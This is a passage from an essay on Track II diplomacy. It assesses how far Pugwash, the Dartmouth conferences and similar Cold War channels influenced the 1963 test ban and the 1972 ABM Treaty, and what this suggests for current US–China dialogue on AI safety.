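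Their argument counts against treaties but is much weaker against unofficial talks, which they do not discuss. The leaks they describe involve smuggled servers, rented computing power and access to commercial models, none of which requires a scientific conference. Their warning about Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology, does apply to technical cooperation, because some of the expertise and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. A workshop teaching participants to make models more capable could have the same result, while one on how governments should report accidents would be far less risky.

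Chinese officials are suspicious too. According to Kimmel, a recent article in Chinese state media accused Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. He thinks Beijing may regard proposals to declare computing power and pause the training of new models as a covert way to contain China. That fear would be reasonable, because declaring where China keeps its most advanced chips would help both inspectors and American officials trying to find out how the chips got past export controls.

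Dodge and Hochberg expect a country that is behind, as China is, to seek arms control because it would slow its rival, whereas Kimmel expects it to avoid arms control until it has caught up, as he believes China is doing with nuclear weapons. The nuclear comparison supports Kimmel's view. China's public proposals on AI, as Dodge and Hochberg describe them, concern international cooperation, shared technology and new institutions rather than limits on AI models.

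Kimmel also agrees with the sceptics that either government may want talks only to look responsible or to delay binding rules, and that the two may mean different things by words such as "secure" and "controllable". He asked seven former American officials who had negotiated with China, and six participants in unofficial AI talks, to rate twelve possible subjects for an official dialogue. The former officials thought only two were more likely than not to produce progress: nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The unofficial participants were more hopeful about nearly every subject.

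A follower of Dodd would say the second group had been charmed. But the groups were very small, Kimmel found most respondents through his own contacts, and official negotiators and scientists see different sides of the Chinese system. Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable. Kimmel recommends starting with the danger that terrorists or other non-state groups might use AI to make chemical or biological weapons, because each government has its own reasons to want the other to succeed in preventing this.

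## The view that scientists matter only when leaders listen

Kimmel advises beginning where both governments already want a result. People who doubt that scientists can persuade governments explain the Cold War dialogues in much the same way. They think an unofficial meeting affects policy only when a participant can reach the leader and the leader is already looking for an opening. The participants may then carry a message or suggest a way around an obstacle.

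This view can easily become circular, because anyone can infer whether a leader was willing to listen from whether the dialogue succeeded. A fair test needs evidence of what the leader wanted before the participants reached him, and that evidence exists for several episodes.

### Routes into the White House

Jerome Wiesner, who had briefed Eisenhower after Lac Beauport, had unusually good access to political leaders compared with other Americans at the early Pugwash meetings. Kennedy had won the presidential election by the time of the Moscow conference in late 1960, and in January he made Wiesner his science adviser. Walt Rostow, an economic historian who had also gone to Moscow, became Kennedy's deputy national security adviser.

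Wiesner took over as presidential science adviser from George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist who had led the work on the explosive charges for the first plutonium bomb. Kistiakowsky had spent years on weapons work and government committees before Eisenhower appointed him in 1959. Neither man owed his access to Pugwash, and a president could have had their advice on nuclear testing without it, although Wiesner could also tell him what Soviet scientists were saying.

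A distinguished position did not guarantee influence either. By the late 1960s Kistiakowsky was vice-president of the National Academy of Sciences, but he could not change Johnson's policy in Vietnam, and in early 1968 he broke with the Pentagon over the war.

### Routes to the Soviet leadership

After Aleksandr Topchiev died in 1962, the physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov came to lead the Soviet Pugwash group. He was a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences and a deputy director of the Kurchatov Institute, the country's main nuclear research centre. He could therefore repeat an American argument, such as the case against missile defences that was later relevant to the ABM Treaty, to weapons scientists and the Party officials who supervised them. But several of these people would normally have to pass the argument on before it reached Brezhnev.

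Georgi Arbatov had a more direct route to the Soviet leadership. A specialist on American politics, he became the first director of the Academy's institute for the study of the United States in 1967. He had worked in the Central Committee under Yuri Andropov, and he helped write Brezhnev's speeches. Americans who talked to him could expect some version of their words to reach top Soviet leaders. But Brezhnev used him mostly to help manage détente, a policy Brezhnev had already chosen. In December 1979, a few Politburo members decided among themselves, without Arbatov, to invade Afghanistan.

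Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist and another vice-president of the Academy, advised Mikhail Gorbachev on nuclear weapons and went with him to summits. He also arranged for the American seismologists to work near Semipalatinsk. Gorbachev later told Joseph Rotblat that Pugwash scientists, among whom he included Arbatov and Velikhov, had been crucial in shaping his views on nuclear weapons. He may have meant it, but he was also being gracious to the man who ran Pugwash. Gorbachev had economic reasons to want a cheaper arms policy, and he chose which experts to keep near him. Arbatov had advised Gorbachev's predecessors for years with much less effect.

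An episode from February 1987 suggests that experts can still matter to a leader who has made up his mind. Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had released from Gorky two months earlier, told a forum in Moscow that the Soviet Union should no longer require limits on American missile defence as a condition for cutting strategic missiles. Two weeks later Gorbachev dropped that condition for medium-range missiles, which cleared the way for the INF Treaty. Aleksandr Yakovlev, one of his closest political advisers, had urged the same step, so Sakharov may have made no difference. But Gorbachev had wanted an agreement for two years without finding the concession that would produce one, so he had a use for advice.

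### Norman Cousins and the Dartmouth conferences

Cousins edited a literary magazine and had no scientific expertise. If access and timing explain the dialogues' influence, he should have been able to do as much as a physicist.

Accounts differ on whose idea the Dartmouth conferences were. Cousins told the Boston broadcaster WGBH in 1986 that Eisenhower had asked him to explore them. He said the president thought that diplomats took fixed positions early because any conciliatory remark might look weak. Private citizens could look for a compromise without risk to either government and report back if they found one. *Six Decades of US-Russia Citizen Dialogue*, a short history by Philip Stewart published by the foundation that long sponsored the meetings, treats the idea as Cousins's own and credits Eisenhower only with approving it.

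The project also needed a willing leader in Moscow. Cousins proposed it to the Soviet Peace Committee in May 1959, and the committee received his jokes better than his criticism of Soviet nuclear tests and the Soviet human rights record. Approval came in October. Alice Bobrysheva, who interpreted at the conferences for decades, was convinced that only Khrushchev's personal intervention could explain the approval. The second conference took place six months after the first, in Crimea, next door to Khrushchev's villa.

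The participants agreed to attend as private citizens, keep the discussions off the record and spend at least five days together. Cousins wanted the Russians to meet a broad range of Americans, so he invited a choreographer and a playwright. But Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *US Soviet Amity in Hanover* (1960) records that he also invited the diplomat George Kennan and Walt Rostow. Within months, both held posts under Kennedy. The Communist Party wanted a platform for denouncing American policy, and for years the meetings provided one. According to Stewart, the participants called such speeches "dumping" and by the early 1980s had learned to confine them to the first hour of a session.

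The third conference, at Andover, Massachusetts, coincided with the Cuban missile crisis. Cousins told WGBH that the Americans offered to put the Russians on the next plane home, but that the Russians chose to stay. He said the meeting then became "something of a minor clearing house", relaying messages among Khrushchev, Kennedy and Pope John XXIII. He also remembered hearing, just before Kennedy's deadline on Saturday evening, that Khrushchev would remove the missiles, but the news came on Sunday morning. Cousins was speaking 24 years later, and his account of the messages needs corroboration.

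Other records support much of the account of what Cousins did next. The Vatican asked him to see Khrushchev about relations with the Church and the release of Josyf Slipyj, a Ukrainian archbishop whom the Soviet authorities had held since 1945. Before leaving, Cousins asked Kennedy whether he had a message for Khrushchev. According to the historian Lawrence Wittner in *Looking Back*, Kennedy wanted Khrushchev to know that he sought peaceful relations and regarded a test ban as an important step. Cousins saw Khrushchev alone for more than three hours in December 1962. Khrushchev said he wanted a treaty "right away" and later released Slipyj.

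The test ban talks soon stalled over how many annual inspections each country would allow on its territory. Khrushchev had persuaded his colleagues to accept two or three because he thought Kennedy would settle for that, but Kennedy then asked for more. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*, Dean Rusk's note of what Cousins told him, gives one explanation. Cousins said that a Soviet intermediary named Zhukov claimed to have heard from Wiesner himself that two or three inspections would be enough, and that Zhukov said Soviet leaders felt "hoodwinked".

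If Wiesner said anything of the kind, his access to Kennedy made the mistake more serious, because Khrushchev would hardly have risked his standing with his colleagues on a remark by a professor who had no connection to the president.

Kennedy sent Cousins back in April 1963 to repair the damage. After six hours with Cousins at his country house, Khrushchev accepted that there had been "an honest misunderstanding" but said that the next move was Kennedy's. Cousins then proposed a speech offering the Russians a new relationship and supplied a draft, which Kennedy's speechwriter Theodore Sorensen drew on for the address at American University on 10 June. Negotiators in Moscow agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty in July.

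Wittner calls Cousins's role critical. Pietrobon (2016), who used secret White House recordings, considers it small but important and previously overlooked. Kennedy and Khrushchev had both said they wanted a test ban before Cousins could have persuaded them. Kennedy told Cousins so in November 1962, and Zhukov explained that Khrushchev needed "some results for his policy" of seeking agreement with the West. Cousins helped them achieve a goal they already had, but he did more than deliver messages. Kennedy's aide Arthur Schlesinger doubted that the State Department would ever have proposed the kind of speech Cousins suggested.

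The Vietnam War halted the conferences after 1964, and they resumed only in 1969, as Bobrysheva recalled in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Alla Bobroshova interview*. At the seventh conference, in 1972, participants and Jewish students at Dartmouth protested against a Soviet tax on emigrants. Moscow relaxed the tax soon afterwards, and Cousins was sure the protests were the reason, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Dartmouth Gives Its Name to US Soviet Understanding*. Congress's threat to withhold trade benefits over the tax seems a likelier reason.

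In later years smaller task forces did much of the work between the full conferences. One dealt with arms control. Another, which grew out of a group on the Middle East, dealt with regional conflicts. Harold Saunders, a former assistant secretary of state, chaired the regional group for a time with Yevgeny Primakov, a future Russian prime minister. In Russian Peace and Democracy's *Harold Saunders (Dartmouth Group), 1992* (1992), Saunders was asked whether the Soviet participants had taken home any particular idea. He thought Arbatov and the retired general Mikhail Milshtein had made "common security" part of their vocabulary, but they had picked it up on an international commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme. He said he could not demonstrate that the task forces' work had done any good.

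James Voorhees's *Dialogue Sustained* is the fullest history of the series. Its publisher claims that the series' impact could never be measured precisely "but it was substantial". Voorhees had worked with Saunders and admired him, but his later essay, *The Value of Dialogue Between Adversaries* (2015), is more restrained. He wrote that dialogue almost never dissolves differences, though it can show each side how the other reasons and where their interests overlap, and give leaders a ready-made channel for testing an idea. He claimed only that policymakers sometimes pay attention.

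### The 1967 channel to Hanoi

In June 1967 Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor who had advised the Johnson administration on Vietnam, attended a Pugwash meeting in Paris. As a result, the French biologist Herbert Marcovitch and Raymond Aubrac, a former French Resistance leader and old friend of Ho Chi Minh, offered to carry messages to North Vietnam. Kissinger passed the offer to Washington, where officials code-named the channel Pennsylvania.

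Few private citizens have had better access during a war than the two Frenchmen. In late July they met Ho and his prime minister, Pham Van Dong, in Hanoi. Dong told them that North Vietnam could not negotiate while American aircraft were bombing it, but that Johnson need not announce a halt publicly. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, pressed the case in Washington. Cooper (1967) noted in *Memorandum for the Record* that by August Johnson's senior advisers were settling the Frenchmen's travel plans over lunch at the White House.

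On 17 and 18 August Kissinger gave the envoys an offer. The United States would stop the bombing if this would "lead promptly to productive discussions" and if North Vietnam would "not take advantage" of the pause. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the Frenchmen objected that the second "if" sounded too much like a condition. Diplomats could have raised the same objection, and the two men seem to have understood how North Vietnam would read the offer.

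Johnson had never believed in the channel and had dismissed it as "just another of those blind alleys that lead nowhere", the historian Robert Brigham recounts in *A Lost Chance for Peace in Vietnam*. He agreed not to bomb the area around Hanoi for ten days from 24 August, when he expected the envoys to be there, but on 18 August he also approved heavier bombing. Bad weather delayed the raids for two days. On the day the envoys were due to leave Paris, American aircraft flew more than 200 sorties, more than on any previous day of the war. Hanoi refused the envoys visas on 21 August and again on 31 August.

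Brigham thinks the raids ended the talks by strengthening the opponents of negotiation in Hanoi. Other historians believe the North Vietnamese were stalling while they prepared the Tet Offensive of January 1968. Either way, the messengers were not at fault. The Defense Department's *Pentagon Papers Part VI C 4* praises the care and accuracy of the exchanges and says both governments treated the channel as a major one. Yet it finds that the channel achieved little except to clarify one American condition, which later American statements muddled again.

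Some of the people involved judged Pennsylvania more kindly. *Raymond Aubrac and Pugwash* (2012) quotes McNamara and a North Vietnamese participant, Nguyen Khac Huynh, who both said that it had prepared the way for the Paris peace talks of 1968. According to Aubrac, Dong always told him that the attempt would have succeeded a year earlier. The Paris talks began only after Tet, when Johnson had cut back the bombing and decided not to run for re-election. Pennsylvania may have made those talks easier to start, but they also required a change in what Johnson wanted.

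### The years after 1979

Relations collapsed after the invasion of Afghanistan, although Pugwash and Dartmouth kept meeting. Arbatov's access, if anything, improved when Andropov, his former superior, became the Soviet leader in November 1982. A year later the Soviet Union walked out of the missile talks in Geneva because NATO had begun to deploy new American missiles in Europe. Arbatov's connection to Andropov did not help the arms controllers when neither government would compromise.

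Officials still found some use for the meetings. Voorhees writes that Alexander Haig, Reagan's first secretary of state, used Dartmouth to pass messages. In 1984 Haig's successor, George Shultz, drew on what the participants had learned about Soviet attitudes to help improve relations. Shultz had already been pressing the administration for better relations with the Soviets, so the information reached someone who was looking for it. This is also a reason to keep a dialogue going when nobody is listening, since Shultz would not have had the participants' help if they had disbanded in 1980.

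### Who can reach Trump and Xi

Several Americans in today's unofficial talks on AI once had the kind of access that Wiesner had. Brookings and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. Two of its American participants, Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, worked in Barack Obama's White House. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Edelman conceded that unofficial talks could never have more access than official ones. He thought unofficial talks were valuable for working out ideas that officials had no time to develop and could disown if necessary.

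Sarah Beran used unofficial talks when she was the senior China official on Biden's National Security Council. China had broken off military talks after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. Beran told NPR, in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, that American officials had used unofficial meetings to float ideas about who might resume the military talks and what the talks would cover. They then negotiated the details through formal channels, and Biden and Xi approved the resumption in 2023. Biden's officials wanted to resume the talks, and the unofficial meetings let them raise the idea discreetly.

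Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, made a larger claim in the same report. He said the Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons "was only possible" because of years of unofficial dialogue. These discussions probably made the idea familiar to both governments. But Shanahan took part in the dialogue, and nobody has traced the statement's wording from those meetings to the two presidents.

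Access on the Chinese side is harder to judge. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, helped found Tsinghua's side of the dialogue with Brookings. Xue Lan, also of Tsinghua, chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. The Politburo has also invited AI scientists to lecture, most recently Zheng Nanning in April 2025, so Chinese leaders do want instruction on the subject. It is much less clear whether they hear what Chinese scientists have learned from Americans, and no public equivalent of Topchiev's letters to the Central Committee exists to settle the question.

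In September 2026 some participants told NPR that the Trump administration was less engaged with unofficial dialogues than earlier administrations had been, and that this made their work harder. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said that such talks needed some support from both governments and that he saw a "vacuum" of leadership. NPR did not say how many participants shared the complaint or what had changed. Trump has since met Xi twice and agreed to a regular dialogue on AI, so it is hard to call the president himself uninterested.

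The difficulty may lie with officials below the leaders. An idea from an unofficial meeting usually needs an official like Beran to pick it up, and the State Department post most closely concerned with the first AI talks no longer exists. With Bessent leading, participants who know the State Department's arms control specialists may now need to know someone at the Treasury. Johnson's envoys had the opposite problem in 1967, when officials were eager to use them but the president was not.

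Even a working channel helps only if both sides agree to use it. Kimmel points out that during the spy balloon crisis of 2023 the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a line set up for emergencies, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

### What former negotiators expect

Kimmel's September 2026 poll is a rough attempt to find out which subjects the two governments might be willing to discuss seriously. He polled seven former officials, who had dealt with China under Obama, Trump and Biden, and six unofficial participants. They scored each of the twelve subjects from 1 to 5, both on how likely an official dialogue was to make meaningful progress on it and on how much it mattered for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

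The unofficial participants considered the subjects more urgent than the officials did. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, four subjects led:

- the use of current or near-future models to make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- biosecurity controls on models;
- risks from non-state actors;
- nuclear risk.

Of these four, the former officials had expected progress only on nuclear risk. The other three rank highly because the respondents thought them important, and perhaps because the unofficial participants were optimistic. This is a reasonable way to choose an agenda, but it does not show that either government is ready to act.

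With so few respondents, one person could change the ranking. If a single official had given a subject 5 instead of 1, the group's average would have risen by more than half a point. All seven officials were American, so the poll doesn't show what their Chinese counterparts would consider feasible. The gap in optimism between the two groups is still worth taking seriously because it covers nearly every subject and because, as one would expect, the people who have negotiated with Chinese officials are less hopeful.

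Kimmel wants the governments to seek the expertise they lack. After Trump and Xi met in May, Washington invited public comments on a new US–China Board of Trade, and he suggests doing the same for AI. Officials could ask companies and scientists which safety efforts would fail without the other government's involvement. He also wants officials to spend more time around the unofficial talks, where they could hear answers from people who have already tested them with Chinese counterparts.

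## Whether Pugwash brought about the treaties of 1963 and 1972

People who credit Pugwash with changing policy usually cite the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the ABM Treaty of 1972. British Pugwash (2025) says the conferences are "widely credited" with laying the foundations for both. Joseph Rotblat was more cautious in Peace Magazine's interview *The impact of Pugwash*, saying that the early meetings mainly educated the American and Soviet scientists who came, and that the results were sometimes visible, as with ABMs. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in *Pugwash in the 21st Century*, refer in passing to the organisation's "modest impact on world politics".

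Pugwash deserves credit for a treaty only if an idea from its meetings reached a leader who would have acted differently without it. The evidence that an idea reached the leaders is unusually good for the 1963 treaty, because Khrushchev and Kennedy discussed a Pugwash proposal in their private letters.

### The black boxes

By 1962 the test ban talks were stuck on underground explosions. Both governments accepted that they could detect tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water from outside the other's territory. But an underground explosion produces a tremor much like a small earthquake, and the Americans wanted the right to send inspectors to the site of a suspicious tremor. In August 1960 the Soviet Union had offered three inspections a year, when the United States was asking for 20. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies",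 according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*.

The tenth Pugwash conference, held in London in early September 1962, discussed automatic seismic stations that might reduce the need for inspectors. The stations, soon known as black boxes, would stand unattended in earthquake regions with their recording equipment sealed. The Federation of American Scientists explained in a newsletter the following March that foreign or international supervisors would oversee the equipment and the collection of its data. The seals would stop the host country from altering the records, and a recording made close to a tremor could help seismologists judge its cause.

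Three weeks after the conference, Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to the president (*Khrushchev to Kennedy*, 1962). He described it as "a sort of mechanical control without men" and offered to accept two or three stations on Soviet territory, with others near the borders. He still thought each country's own instruments were good enough, but he would agree to the stations if they removed American doubts. He was encouraged that prominent Americans at the conference had approved, and wrote that "it appears that the scientists are already in agreement."

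Historians seldom find evidence of influence this direct. Khrushchev mentioned the conference by name, and his offer would have put sealed instruments on Soviet soil less than a year after he had rejected inspection altogether. He wrote before the Cuban missile crisis, so the crisis cannot explain the offer.

Whether the idea came from independent scientists is less certain. Khrushchev credited two British participants, Edward Bullard and William Penney. Kennedy did the same in October, but by December he was saying that he had heard of it as a Soviet proposal. A November newspaper report, now in New Zealand's Papers Past archive, credited three Americans and three Russians. Henry Kissinger and Bertrand Russell argued about the scheme on the letters page of *The New York Times*, and Rotblat offered to settle the matter from Pugwash's records, as the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail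 for 117635* shows. The origin matters because Soviet delegates usually came with instructions. If they brought the proposal, Khrushchev was citing the scientists' approval of his own government's idea.

Kennedy's reply, *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, called the suggestions interesting. But his scientists wanted many more than two or three stations. He said a modest number of inspections would also be necessary, because the stations would still leave some tremors unexplained.

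Kennedy gave more detail on 28 December, in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963). Khrushchev had already named three sites, all outside the regions with the most earthquakes. Kennedy explained that stations there would help to detect tremors but would do little to identify which were earthquakes. For that he wanted several stations around Kamchatka and several around Tashkent, though some could go in neighbouring countries such as Japan and Pakistan. The British government had taken much the same position nine days earlier, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 19 December 1962 vol 669 c183W* (1962). In January Khrushchev agreed to move two of the stations.

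Kennedy also corrected Khrushchev's belief that the scientists' agreement carried official weight in Washington. The Americans who signed the Pugwash statement had spoken for themselves and not discussed it with responsible officials, and none of them was a seismologist. Soviet scientists did not sign such statements without permission, and Khrushchev may have assumed that the Americans had it too.

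### Two or three inspections

On 19 December 1962 Khrushchev made a larger concession, accepting two or three inspections a year. The Cuban crisis probably influenced this decision more than Pugwash did. Alexander Korneichuk, a playwright and friend of Khrushchev's who led the Soviet delegation at Dartmouth, told Norman Cousins that month that some people in Moscow were reserving judgement on the retreat from Cuba until it produced agreements with Washington. Cousins described the conversation in *The improbable triumvirate: Khrushchev, Kennedy, and Pope John* (1971).

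Zhukov blamed Jerome Wiesner for the misunderstanding over the number of inspections. According to the State Department memorandum, he also insisted that Khrushchev had expected three inspections and three automatic stations to satisfy the United States completely. In his own letter, Khrushchev gave a different source for the number. He believed that Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, had mentioned a number between two and four to Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister.

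In a letter that reached Washington as *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963), Dean denied having agreed to two or three inspections. He recalled that when Kuznetsov asked in late October whether the United States could accept that number, he answered "emphatically no" but added that the Americans would be reasonable if Moscow accepted obligatory inspection in principle.

In November Kuznetsov reminded Dean that he had spoken of a "small" number of inspections, and Dean explained what he meant. The United States wanted one inspection for every five unidentified tremors. Soviet scientists had claimed that there were at most 60 of these a year, which would mean 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were many more, which could raise the number of inspections to 20. Better instruments might bring it down to eight or ten. By the Soviet scientists' estimate, three inspections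 would have covered one suspicious tremor in twenty. Dean added that a quota of two or three would amount to one, because the inspectors would never dare to use the last of them. Kuznetsov replied that there could then be no agreement.

Dean was defending himself, but a State Department officer had attended the November meeting with him, and he had reported on it at the time. If his account is accurate, the word "small" could have caused the trouble without anyone lying. Kuznetsov had already suggested two or three and had good reason to hope that the Americans meant the same by "small".

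Khrushchev's September letter contains another misunderstanding. He thanked Kennedy for agreeing in principle to suspend underground tests once they had banned all others, but Kennedy had no intention of doing so. Naftali and Zelikow, in *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*, suggest that the error came from a remark by Robert Kennedy to the Soviet ambassador. So scientists were not the only people who gave Moscow the wrong impression. But Dean had instructions, a witness and a written report, and Kennedy could correct the Soviet version of what Dean had said within nine days, whereas Wiesner's alleged remark reached the secretary of state only at third hand.

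The United States later came down to seven inspections while the Soviet Union stayed at three, according to *Tim Brac Writes On Test Ban Treaties* (Brac, 1984). The governments gave up on banning underground tests and banned the rest.

### What the 1963 treaty left out

The three governments signed the treaty only 21 days after the final negotiations began in Moscow, according to ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), a collection of diplomats' recollections. Because the treaty permits underground tests, it needed neither inspectors nor black boxes. Pugwash's best-documented contribution to the test ban therefore concerned the proposed ban on underground tests, which failed.

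In September 1962 Khrushchev had already noted that the two governments agreed about how to monitor tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. He held back from a partial ban because he also wanted a temporary halt to underground testing, and he suggested five years. Kennedy refused, saying that he could not ask the Senate to approve a treaty that might lapse if the underground talks failed. The 1963 treaty contains no such halt, so Khrushchev must have given way, but the letters about black boxes do not show why.

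Pugwash may have helped in ways that are harder to trace. *Unarmed Forces*, a Physics Today review of Matthew Evangelista's book of the same name, praises his detailed account of how Khrushchev's thinking on the test ban developed. But Khrushchev had other sources of scientific advice. According to the National Security Archive, the governments sponsored their own Conference of Experts in Geneva in the summer of 1958, where scientists studied how to detect tests by air sampling, sound, seismic waves and electromagnetic signals. Pugwash seems to have made a comprehensive ban slightly more likely, but there is much less reason to think that it produced the partial one.

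### The argument against missile defence

For the ABM Treaty, the idea in question is the one behind strategic stability, that a defence against missiles can make war more likely. This applies even to a defence too weak to stop every missile that survives a first strike. Suppose a country can intercept 70 warheads. If its rival strikes first with 1,000, 930 get through. But if the country strikes first and leaves its rival with only 100 warheads, just 30 get through. The interceptors therefore protect the country much better if it attacks first. In a crisis, each government would have to worry that the other had noticed this, and would be more tempted to fire before it lost its own missiles.

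The defence would also encourage the rival to build more weapons. Suppose the rival expects to lose nine-tenths of its force in a surprise attack and wants 100 warheads to reach their targets. Without the defence, it needs 1,000 warheads. If the defence can stop 70 warheads, the rival needs 170 to survive the attack and must therefore have 1,700, which is 700 more.

These sums assume that the interceptors work, which was doubtful in the 1960s. But a defence that looked as if it might work could have had much the same effect, because a cautious military planner would have to allow for it.

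### From American physicists to the Soviet leadership

Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell University, made the fullest case that the argument against ABMs changed Soviet policy. In *Unarmed Forces*, he was answering a widespread opinion that groups such as Pugwash had a negligible effect on the Cold War. He argued that American scientists developed the argument and then persuaded influential Soviet scientists of it, at Pugwash and at smaller meetings that grew out of Pugwash. In his account, the Soviet scientists passed the argument on to their leaders, who agreed to limit ABMs because of it.

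Several sources support the claim that the Americans persuaded their Soviet colleagues. In *Arms Control Physics*, the American physicist Frank von Hippel dates the crucial conversations to 1964, when the Americans proposed a treaty, arguing that a determined enemy could defeat an ABM system and that building one would speed up the arms race. He writes that Lev Artsimovich, the head of Soviet fusion research, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, later helped win over their government.

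In the 1980s a committee of Soviet scientists recalled much the same thing in a letter to the Federation of American Scientists, although they dated the persuasion to the late 1960s. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's Unofficial Arms Control Advisers* describes the letter, in which they also asked whether American scientists had since changed their minds, so they had a reason to remind the Americans of their old arguments. It is still significant that they volunteered that they had learned from the Americans.

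Much of the discussion took place in the Soviet–American study group on disarmament that Leo Szilard had proposed. The Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led its American members from 1962 until 1975. *Communicators in the Cold War* calls the group an epistemic community and a political success story, and credits it with persuading the Soviet Union to accept an approach to arms control that had been alien to it. Kubbig (1998), using sources that nobody had systematically evaluated before, also considers the Pugwash meetings historically significant but says the sources show the meetings' limitations.

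There is much less evidence about the leaders themselves. While writing the book, Evangelista told an interviewer that the Soviet archives contained less than one might hope, according to notes published in *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (Russian Peace and Democracy, 1994).

### A test of six claims

A case study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022 reassessed Evangelista's account part by part. It used the ABM Treaty to test six common claims about Track II talks, to help determine whether philanthropists should fund them. Most of the evidence came from Evangelista's book, so the study does not independently confirm his account.

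| Claim about Track II talks | Support from the ABM case | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Participants come up with new policies | None | The Americans already had the argument and came to persuade |
| Participants change their minds | Strong | The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year |
| They would not have changed their minds anyway | Weak | Soviet scientists had few other chances to discuss the subject with Americans, but some critics of ABMs reached the same view by reading and reflection |
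| They change their government's policy | Weak | The scientists had access to leaders, but hardly any record survives of what they told them |
| Talks share information and build relationships | None for information, strong for relationships | The scientists came to trust each other, but the governments did not use the meetings to exchange their plans |
| Talks promote solutions that both sides can accept and that improve policy | Weak | The treaty improved relations but had little direct effect on the arms race |

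The finding that no new policy came out of the meetings fits Emanuel Adler's account, in which American strategists had developed the theory at home. Scientists did propose the black boxes at Pugwash, and both leaders were discussing the proposal within weeks, but the governments never included them in a treaty. So no one can trace a new idea from a Pugwash meeting to a signed agreement in either case.

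The conferences alone do not seem to have changed the Soviet scientists' minds. The head of their delegation changed his position after informal meetings with Americans during 1964, and two Americans who saw him before and after credited those meetings with the change. Pugwash mattered because it had introduced the people involved.

The author also answered well the objection that Soviet scientists could simply have read the American argument in journals. An American article would explain why missile defence was bad for the United States, whereas an American in conversation could explain why it was bad for the Soviet Union, and could return to the subject when the first attempt failed. This probably mattered a great deal, because the Soviet military still planned to strike first if it saw an American attack coming. Anyone used to thinking that way would not have found it obvious that rewarding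 a first strike was an objection to missile defence.

Soviet leaders could hear about these discussions in several ways. Scientists who went to Pugwash had personal and institutional ties to Brezhnev, the prime minister and the commission that handled arms control. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limiting ABMs and a Soviet military official argued against it, and the leaders learned of their disagreement. Soviet officials attended a meeting of the study group that December.

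The Soviet government later used the scientists' reasoning in public and in private talks with the Americans. Evangelista takes this as further evidence that the argument had reached the Soviet leadership. But the case study points out that a government that wanted a treaty for other reasons might have used the same language to please the Americans.

### The case for a cheap concession

Soviet leaders may have agreed to limit ABMs because they thought the weapons would never work. Their existing projects had failed, and internal assessments had cast doubt on whether the technology was viable. Brezhnev also wanted an arms control agreement with the United States. If he thought missile defence was hopeless, he could have given it up to get an agreement without believing that defences were dangerous.

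On this account, the treaty would probably have come about without the scientists' warnings about a first strike. Even if leaders needed those warnings, they could have heard them from American officials during the arms talks that began in 1969.

Evangelista replies that Soviet leaders were still too hopeful about missile defence for these considerations to have been enough. The case study treats the two possibilities as about equally likely. That makes the chance that the scientists made the difference at most about half, and it should be somewhat lower because their advice also had to reach the leaders. The case study nevertheless calls the treaty an example of a "big win" for Track II diplomacy. One reader objected that this was hard to reconcile with evidence the study had rated as weak, and asked for explicit probabilities.

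The two explanations are partly compatible. The Americans had told their Soviet colleagues that missile defence would be futile as well as dangerous, since an attacker could defeat it with fairly simple countermeasures. If Soviet advisers became pessimistic partly because of what Americans had told them, then Pugwash contributed to the pessimism that is offered as the alternative explanation. To find out whether this happened, historians would need to know who wrote the internal assessments and whether those people had talked to the Americans.

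The case study's author thought the 1972 treaty made later negotiations easier and showed that the two governments could at least describe nuclear strategy in the same terms. But neither country was about to build a defence against an all-out attack anyway, and the Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing quickly after the treaty.

### The trouble with a famous success

In 2019 Paul Rubinson reviewed the scholarship on the Pugwash conferences with funding from Open Philanthropy, an American foundation, through a grant to the Urban Institute. The foundation concluded that he had made a "fairly strong case" that Pugwash had influenced national and international politics. The historians he read associated Pugwash especially with the 1963 test ban, and also with the ABM Treaty. He cited people closely involved in the negotiations who directly credited the conferences.

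Rubinson's *Pugwash literature review* (2019) also explains why it is hard to judge how much influence Pugwash had. The conferences were private, the organisation was complicated, and it kept no institutional archive. Historians have had to rely heavily on participants' memories and whatever governments wrote down. Participants are more likely to remember conversations that seemed to produce results, and a negotiator who thanks the scientists may not have considered what would have happened without them.

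The choice of case creates a further difficulty, because researchers study Pugwash for its fame, and it is famous partly because people believe it helped to produce these treaties. A doctoral student in the history of arms control who read the case study warned of this. The student also questioned generalising from one case, a doubt that applies to Adler's article too.

The author replied that the study aimed to find out how much such talks could achieve at their best. This is a reasonable aim for a philanthropist who expects a few great successes to make up for many failures, but it does not show how many failures to expect. The same reader suggested comparing Pugwash with a similar conference that had a different outcome, or listing every major Track II dialogue, including the forgotten ones.

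## How scientists showed that a test ban could be verified

The 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests. Research on detecting them produced better evidence than most Cold War dialogues did, because the scientists installed instruments and published what they recorded.

### From tremor to yield

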